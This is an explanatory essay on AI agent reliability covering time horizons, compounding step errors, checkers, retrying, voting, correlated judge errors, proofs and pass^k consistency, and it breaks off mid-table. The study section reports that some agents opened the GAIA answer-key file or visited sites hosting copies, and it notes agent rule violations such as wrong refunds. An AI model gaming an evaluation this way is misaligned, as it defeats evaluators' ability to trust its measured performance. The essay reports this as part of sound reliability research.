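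The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that rarely fails would fail a 30-minute task about 15 times as often as a two-minute one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. It rises steadily above 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

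The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated horizon at the high reliability companies care about. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, gives 44 seconds. On a 48-hour task, however, the logistic curve gives the higher success rate, 28% compared with 6% for the constant failure rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

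### Does the failure rate rise during a task?

Zhao proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely METR measured it, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. If tasks differ enough in difficulty, the overall curve still looks as if the rate were falling.

Repeated attempts can help separate the explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task with the same failure rate. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only about 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises during a task and is roughly 50% higher after two hours than after one.

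So analyses of the same data have found constant, falling and rising failure rates. The analysis that found a rising rate accounts for differences between tasks, which makes its result more believable than a falling rate inferred directly from the curve. But it assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and METR's data can't test that.

Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task that a program could score step by step. The models did each problem in a short version and a version with twice as many steps, and Zhao compared their accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps in the longer version. The biggest cause seems to have been the longer lists in the longer versions, which accounted for about half of the effect in one model.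 When Zhao kept the lists the same and only asked for more steps, the effect was small in one model and reversed in the other.

These are small artificial problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. But if the effect does occur there, the success rate per step falls as the job gets longer, and pⁿ overestimates the chance of finishing a long job. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right in a 100-step job has a 90% chance of completing it. At the same rate, it would have an 82% chance of completing a 200-step job. If the extra length lowers its rate per step to 99.8%, that chance drops to 67%. The billing company could avoid some of this loss by splitting the database move into smaller jobs and giving the agent only the records each one needs.

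### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that agents repair

In Zhao's experiments, models did worse even on the first steps, so earlier mistakes can't be the whole explanation. But mistakes can also make later steps worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a long task, so that the models only had to carry out one simple step after another. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because the history grew longer and partly because models were more likely to go wrong when that history contained their own earlier errors. Larger models were just as prone to this second effect, but models that reasoned before answering were much less so.

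Zhao cites later work by Li and colleagues (2026), who found that combining sub-tasks made models do worse on each one, even though the sub-tasks were independent. They suspect that models have an implicit budget for reasoning, so a longer list leaves less for each sub-task.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right effectively gets 99.9% right if it notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do harm. This raises its success rate on the 100-step job from 37% to 90%. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check should encourage such repairs, since an attempt in which the agent makes a mistake, fixes it and passes the check scores as well as one with no mistakes.

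In 2025, agents failed at a roughly constant rate over the course of a task, which Ord took as a sign that they were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better, completing about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of tasks around 12 hours long. A constant failure rate would predict only 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which understates the gap. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the strongest people may account for most of the successes on long tasks, since METR's human curve pools people of different abilities.

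Horizon data can't show how much agents repair their own mistakes, because METR scores only the end of a task. A step the agent got right looks the same as one it broke and then fixed. How much an agent repairs probably depends heavily on what it is working on. If it breaks the sales-tax code, a test fails within minutes and it can try again. If it uses the wrong import duty on page two of the report on Brazil, nothing fails, and the next eighteen pages build on the mistake. Easy checking thus makes long tasks more feasible even when no person looks at the work until the end. Developers can also add checks or votes at each step.

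### Long tasks outside the benchmark

Company data from late 2026 suggest that high reliability is much harder to reach in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how the company's researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

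In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates 80% horizons from OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google, and compares them with forecasts that extend METR's trend. The calculated horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam puts the forecast for the best models in September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 177 times as long as Google's.

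If a three-hour task is typical of the group with 46% success, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, so 12 minutes is surprisingly short. One possible reason is that some requests fail at any length because the instructions are unclear or the task is impossible. Suppose this is true of 15% of requests, and the agent has a constant failure rate on the rest. To reach 80% overall, it has to succeed at 94% of the feasible requests, which makes the 80% horizon about a ninth of the 50% horizon. There would be no 99% horizon, even for a better agent, until people gave it better instructions.

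Naam's comparison is less damaging to METR than the title suggests. The 26.7 hours is an estimate that starts from a different index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones. It expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. But anyone who relied on the chart and planned to hand over day-long research jobs at 80% reliability would have been badly disappointed.

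### Why small gains per step matter so much

The compounding rule also gives optimists their best argument. With the required success rate set at 50%, Liang's formula for unchecked stretches of work gives these lengths, to the nearest step:

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, but on a test of single steps, progress seems to have nearly stopped. Sinha and colleagues call this the illusion of diminishing returns, and it can mislead people who judge new models by short questions. If each step gets harder as tasks get longer, as in Zhao's experiments, the gain is smaller than the table shows. METR's trend already includes that effect, because METR measures whole tasks.

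Halving a constant failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, which would explain why METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same pace. Under this model, each further nine of reliability requires a tenfold increase in horizon, or about 3.3 doublings. When horizons doubled every seven months, Ord therefore expected each nine to take about two years. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, it would take one year. If success rates instead follow the logistic curve through a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, each nine takes about five doublings, or 18 months at the same doubling time.

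Suppose the database move would take a person 12 hours, and an agent now has a 50% chance of completing it. If the 3.6-month pace continues and applies to this kind of work, agents would reach a 99% success rate on the move in about 22 months assuming a constant failure rate, or in about three years assuming the logistic curve.

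## Raising reliability by checking, retrying and voting

If the billing company doesn't want to wait two or three years for an agent that can move its database with 99% reliability, it can check its current agent's work and have the agent try again when the check fails.

Suppose the agent's output is right with probability p, and a checker accepts every right output along with a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then

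p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Agent's success rate | Accuracy after a check with f = 10% | Accuracy after a check with f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |

As in the earlier billing example, a checker with f = 10% adds about one nine to an agent that is already reliable. But an agent that succeeds 1% of the time produces 99 wrong outputs for every right one, so more than 90% of the outputs the same checker accepts are wrong. For 99% of the accepted outputs to be right, f would have to be about 1 in 9,800. So a test suite that works well for routine bug fixes can be very weak evidence that an agent has solved a hard problem.

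Real checkers also reject some correct outputs. If a checker accepts a share t of correct outputs, f/t replaces f in the formula. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an agent with one attempt at each bug in SWE-bench Verified fixed 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% after an AI checker filtered its fixes, because the checker rejected good fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

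### Retrying until something passes

At a 1% success rate, 459 independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one is right (this is pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ). But the company still has to find the right one. If the agent submits the first attempt that the checker accepts, Iyengar's formula gives the chance that this attempt is right:

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ), where s = p + (1 − p)f

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. The first factor is the accuracy among accepted outputs, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. With p = 1% and f = 10%:

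| Attempts | At least one is right | Agent submits a right answer | Agent submits a wrong answer | Agent submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 62% | 32% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% | 91% | almost 0 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 3 right answers and 29 wrong ones per hundred tasks. With 10 attempts, the company would at least have known that those 32 tasks had failed.

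Retrying works much better for an agent that is already fairly reliable. At p = 90%, a second attempt raises the share of correct submissions from 90% to 98.1%, while wrong ones rise only from 1% to 1.1%. The agent now completes most of the jobs that a developer would have had to redo.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) were the first to state clearly that if a checker sometimes passes wrong answers, no amount of computing can raise accuracy past a certain point. They had models write programs for two sets of small coding problems, used each benchmark's original tests as the checker, and ran much longer test suites to see which accepted programs worked. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

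Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, so some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. Stroebl and colleagues also scored a right program as 1 and a wrong one as -4. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models in this test, even if computing was free, and it falls to zero when the penalty for a mistake is large enough.

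Accuracy among accepted programs also falls with more attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. The agent solves the easy ones within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to tasks where a wrong program is more likely to pass than a right one. These differences in difficulty also make the simple formula for k attempts too optimistic. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give a 96% chance of success. The actual rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

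In Iyengar's data on one of the benchmarks Stroebl and colleagues used, the original tests accept only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This can still be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model succeeds 20% of the time and a strong one 90%, then at these rates 5.7% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's.

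For the billing company, the same test suite may therefore add less reliability to a better agent. With f = 1.5%, the tests let through one in 67 wrong programs. With f = 31%, they let through nearly one in three, so they add only half a nine. A company that upgrades its agent should measure f again.

### Trained and combined checkers

Many jobs have no test suite, so researchers have tried to build better checkers out of AI models. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 weak checkers. Their system, Weaver, estimates how much to trust each checker mainly from how often the checkers agree, and needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. A model wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one. Its picks were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer and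 91.9% for a perfect checker. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked checkers gave 69.1%, barely better than the 68.4% for taking the first answer.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) instead used reinforcement learning with known answers to train one model to judge maths solutions. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5% on the AIME 2024 problems. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a checker for agents that answer research questions by searching. The checker splits each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against the evidence for each part. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents Scout, a small model that reads several of an agent's attempts at a long task and picks the best.

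This table converts the gains into nines. The starting point is a single attempt, and for Scout it is a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6:

| Checker | Test | Single attempt | With checker | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | Average of four question sets | 68.4% | 87.7% | 0.4 |
| Heimdall | AIME 2025 | 54.2% | 83.3% | 0.4 |
| FineVerify, 16 attempts | BrowseComp-Plus | 49.5% | 70.0% | 0.2 |
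| Scout | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 0.3 |
| Scout | SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% | 0.04 |

None of these gains reaches half a nine, although some look impressive as percentages. Scout had little room to improve on SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests limit even a perfect agent to about 84%. It had also trained mostly on other kinds of tasks.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a larger gain. On problems where some of 32 attempts were right and others wrong, its trained checker picked a wrong one 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. That is a gain of 0.9 nines, but the task was Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and a calculator can check the answers perfectly.

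A checker's performance on one set of questions is also a poor guide to its performance on another. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores on a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from an older model, and got about 43%. A single AI judge did better, at 46% to 49%.

### Voting on a million small steps

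Voting can improve reliability without a checker. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of five 99.1%. But voting favours whichever answer is most common, so it can also lower reliability. If an agent is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. On the maths problems in Iyengar's data, voting never raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy much above 43%, although with enough attempts the model produced a right answer to 98% of them.

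*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much voting can do in ideal conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution went wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

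Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate job for gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. For every move, they kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of an error-free run. With p = 99.9%:

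| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote adds as many nines of reliability as a single answer already has, which here is three. Adding nines this way takes far less work than the march of nines. With a required lead of three votes, the real system made every move without an error.

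Voting works this well only if the mistakes are independent. In a trial, the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The team also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or unusually long. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. This filtering helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

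Giving each agent only one move also mattered, because two attempts at a long series of moves rarely match from start to finish. At 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost of the run by roughly 20,000.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers put the winning strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to apply it. Each move depends only on the previous move and where the disks are now, and has one right answer that a program can match exactly. The team could also measure the error rate beforehand, because the right moves are known. (A short conventional program solves the whole puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to test long execution.)

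Moving the billing database has some steps like this, such as converting a date to a new format. Merging duplicate customers is harder. If the agent gets a merge right 60% of the time, requiring a lead of ten votes would raise that to 98%, but would take about 48 votes per merge. This assumes that the agent has a 60% chance on every customer. If it gets most customers right but consistently confuses two brothers at the same address, more votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting wouldn't work for the report on Brazil, because no two attempts would match.

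Someone first has to divide the job into steps. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having agents do the dividing, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open which important problems can't be divided this way.

### When checkers share blind spots

Adding checkers runs into the same problem as adding votes. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and each checker passes 10% of its wrong outputs. An output has to get past all of them. The last column assumes that 5% of wrong outputs get past every checker, however many there are:

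| Number of checkers | Accuracy if their mistakes are independent | Accuracy with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.4% |

With the blind spot, the second checker adds about a third of a nine, the third adds almost nothing, and accuracy cannot exceed about 99.4%.

Models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

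In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

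All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. That is about 16% of an average judge's errors, so the 5% in the table above may be optimistic. But people often disagree on the questions Kohli used, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. There is less room for disagreement about whether a sales-tax calculation is wrong.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar limit on questions with clearer answers. All 67 models failed the same 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, 7.9% of coding problems and 12.7% of GPQA questions without answer options. Neither voting among them nor picking the best model for each question could therefore score above 94.8%, or 1.3 nines, on the maths problems. The maths figure rests on just 17 problems, with a confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, and an error in the answer key would also make it look as if every model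 had failed.

Choosing checkers from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept shares e₁ and e₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims independently, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between pairs drawn from 15 open models. At that correlation, both checkers would accept 3.3% of false claims, so the second checker adds about half a nine of reliability instead of a whole one.

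They also tried reading the models' internal activity with simple classifiers instead of asking for a verdict. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in the models' accuracy mattered more than differences in family, so the company should usually choose the most accurate additional reviewer it can find before considering which developer made it.

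More checks of the same kind may not help at all. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine verdicts improved the final score by up to 4.8 points. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies AI checkers that write tests for code based on a false premise about the task. Increasing the tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one set of problems and reduced wrong selections by less than three points on another.

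*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warned that AI checkers would create false confidence. Kohli's panels support this warning, since even when all nine verdicts matched, they were wrong one time in eleven. But AI checking is still useful. In the example above, the second checker stopped two-thirds of the errors that got past the first.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each label both claims true, they must share at least one error. The billing company could ask its AI reviewers whether an invoice is too high, and separately whether it is correct or too low. This wouldn't catch reviewers that are consistently wrong, and careful reviewers rarely contradict themselves. Adding a different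 kind of check, such as comparing invoices with the signed contracts, is probably better than adding another AI reviewer.

### Proofs and specifications

The strongest check is a formal proof. Someone writes a specification of what a program must do in a mathematical language, and the agent supplies the program with a proof that it meets the specification for every possible input. A small proof-checking program goes through the proof line by line, as in machine-checked mathematics. If the proof checker is sound, every program it accepts meets the specification, so f is zero relative to the specification. There is then no limit to how far retrying can raise reliability. Even an agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts will almost certainly produce a valid proof within 1,000 attempts.

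An agent can also prove that a single answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer to a checker. The answer for 12 and 18 is 6, and one proof is that 6 divides both numbers and anything that divides both must also divide their difference, which is 6. The checker follows fixed rules and has a provably small chance of accepting a wrong answer, even from a model designed to get wrong answers past those rules.

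Ordinary training gave a model that was right 99.8% of the time but proved none of its answers. The best self-proving version was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.7% of the time. It was less accurate, but its user knows which 3.3% of answers are unproved and need redoing, while the ordinary model's user can't tell which 0.2% are wrong. Finding a common divisor is much easier than proving a billing program correct, so we can't infer from this result how often agents could do the latter.

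A proof also leaves the risk that the specification is wrong. Suppose the company asks for a program that sorts invoices by date and specifies only that the output must be in date order. A program that deletes every invoice meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that every invoice appears exactly once. Likewise, an agent can prove that a program charges 8% sales tax on every order, and the proof will be valid even if the correct rate is 9%.

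Proofs can't catch a mistake in the specification, because they only show that the program meets it. If 1% of the company's specifications are wrong, its verified programs can't do better than two nines, however many proofs it demands. Someone who knows what the invoices should contain still has to read the specification. It may be much shorter than the program, which makes it easier to check, and once it is right the company can reuse it for every later version.

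## How consistently agents succeed in tests

Suppose the billing company tries two agents on the same ten jobs. Agent A always gets nine of them right and always fails the tenth, which is merging duplicate customers. Agent B gets each job right 90% of the time. Their average success rates are equal, but the agents behave very differently:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
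| A job succeeds five times out of five (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| A job succeeds at least once in five attempts (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| All ten jobs succeed on the first try | never | 35% |

If an agent succeeds at a job with probability p, its pass^k for that job, the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts, is pᵏ. Its score on a test is the average pass^k over all the jobs. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a customer-service test.

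If the company repeats these jobs every month and can't check the results, it should prefer agent A. After a few trials it will know to give the duplicates to a developer and leave the other nine jobs to the agent. If the company has a good test suite, it should prefer agent B, because a job that fails will probably work on the second attempt, whereas agent A would keep failing on the duplicates. For a single job picked at random, with no check, the choice of agent makes no difference.

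Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. *WRIT* (2026) gives a common method. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 60% and a pass^5 of zero. Other testers raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the same runs. Two pass^5 scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same method.

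### Repeated runs of recent agents

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. These counts come from three tests published between August and November 2026:

| Test | Agent | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36 | 15 |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47 | 9 |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | A Claude Sonnet model | 5 | 24 | 12 |
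| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.2 | 20 | 430 | 44 |

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, recommends Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can check several attempts and GPT-6 Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, so a single attempt at a random task is slightly more likely to succeed with Claude. The recommendation of GPT-6 Astra therefore holds only for users who already know which tasks it solves every time.

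*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes about 22% of the variation in the Sonnet model's recorded scores to which run the testers happened to save. A company that tests an agent once on each job and lists the successes will therefore include some jobs the agent does unreliably.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. It calculates pass^20 by raising the observed success rate on each task to the power 20, so 19 successes in 20 runs count as 36%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. If GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%. GPT-6 Astra is much closer to agent A, since it nearly always solves many of the tasks and mostly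 fails others.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. It tests agents on long chains of requests to other programs, in which each request depends on earlier ones. Each of the 19 models solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the 467 tasks at least once in five runs, but the share solved in all five runs (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate for the leading models, but 26.3 points below it for gpt-5.4-mini.

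Agents are less consistent at some kinds of work. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents as coworkers in an organisation. On its 100 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score but solved only 47% to 50% of them every time in three runs. (The figure is a range because the testers couldn't grade some runs.) The share of tasks that an agent solved in some runs but not others ranged from 19.2% for Kimi K3.1 to 47.0% for Claude Opus 5.5.

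### The Princeton reliability study

An agent can also be unreliable in ways that pass^k doesn't measure. It might fail when a customer words a request differently, or sound equally sure of right and wrong answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
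|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
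| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Under the formula in the first row, a task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it solves it in four runs or one, and 0.04 if it solves it in three runs or two. Agent A would score 1, and agent B about 0.71 on average. This result makes up a third of the consistency score. Another third measures how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, and the rest measures how steady its costs and running times are.

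An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in this formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, the error gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. Readers alerted the researchers, and the final version uses the formula in the table.

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps, such as searching the web and reading a spreadsheet. Each also attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that were left after faulty ones were removed. The researchers ran every task five times. They switched off the models' deliberate randomness where possible, which may make the agents look more consistent than they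 are in ordinary use.

To test robustness, the researchers made some of the agent's requests to tools fail. They also changed the format of the data it received, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM", and had GPT-4o reword the tasks the way a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and typos. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Agents could open a file that contained the answer key to the GAIA benchmark, and some went straight to websites that host a copy. The final version of the study removes the key and blocks common sites of this kind.

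### What two years of new models changed

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

The improvement looks small partly because of the scale. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the most reliable agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the least reliable agent's shortfall of 0.31. The lack of progress on GAIA is stronger evidence, because changing the scale wouldn't turn it into a gain.

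Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run, but often in a different order. That makes their work harder to audit, even when the result is right. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. The formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. In *APIFlow-Bench*, where pass^5 gives no credit for consistent failure, small models were less consistent than the leading ones. The *APIFlow-Bench* result is more relevant to a company that wants to hand over work.

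Most models scored close to 1 for coping with failed requests and changed formats, but rewording the task hurt several of them, mainly on GAIA. The test of failed requests was mild, though. In the published procedure, 20% of requests hit a fault, and the test software retries each of those up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. So only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of requests end in an error that the agent must handle.

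*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions of the same tasks that contain realistic hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks averaged 92.9% on those and 46.3% on the hazardous versions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even with four attempts. Retrying wouldn't fix most of these failures, because all 13 models that were run four times had more tasks they never solved than tasks they solved only sometimes.

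Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the remaining violations were minor. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is especially serious for a billing company. The judge in these safety tests was a language model, so it may have missed some violations.

### Do agents know when they are wrong?

If an agent could tell which of its jobs had gone wrong, the billing company would need to check only those. Suppose the agent does 1,000 jobs and gets 100 wrong, and the company reviews the 200 jobs the agent is least confident about. If those include 80 of the errors, 97.5% of the remaining 800 jobs are right. If the agent reports 90% confidence on every job, the company has to pick the 200 at random. It will find about 20 errors, and only about 90% of the other 800 jobs will be right.

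The agent that always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its average success rate. But it lacks discrimination, the ability to give its successes higher confidence than its failures. Researchers measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing.

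Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination hadn't clearly improved on GAIA, and it had got worse in some of the newest models. It had improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most agents, keeping only the τ-bench results they were most confident about was no better than keeping results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could pick out their successes there, and only modestly well.

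The study's predictability score partly hides this weakness. The most reliable agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 74.6% and a predictability score of 0.84. An agent with the same accuracy that reported 74.6% confidence every time would score about 0.81, even though its confidence would not help anyone decide what to check.

Late-2026 results on factual questions also show large differences in whether models admit that they don't know. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent benchmarking firm, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

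| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
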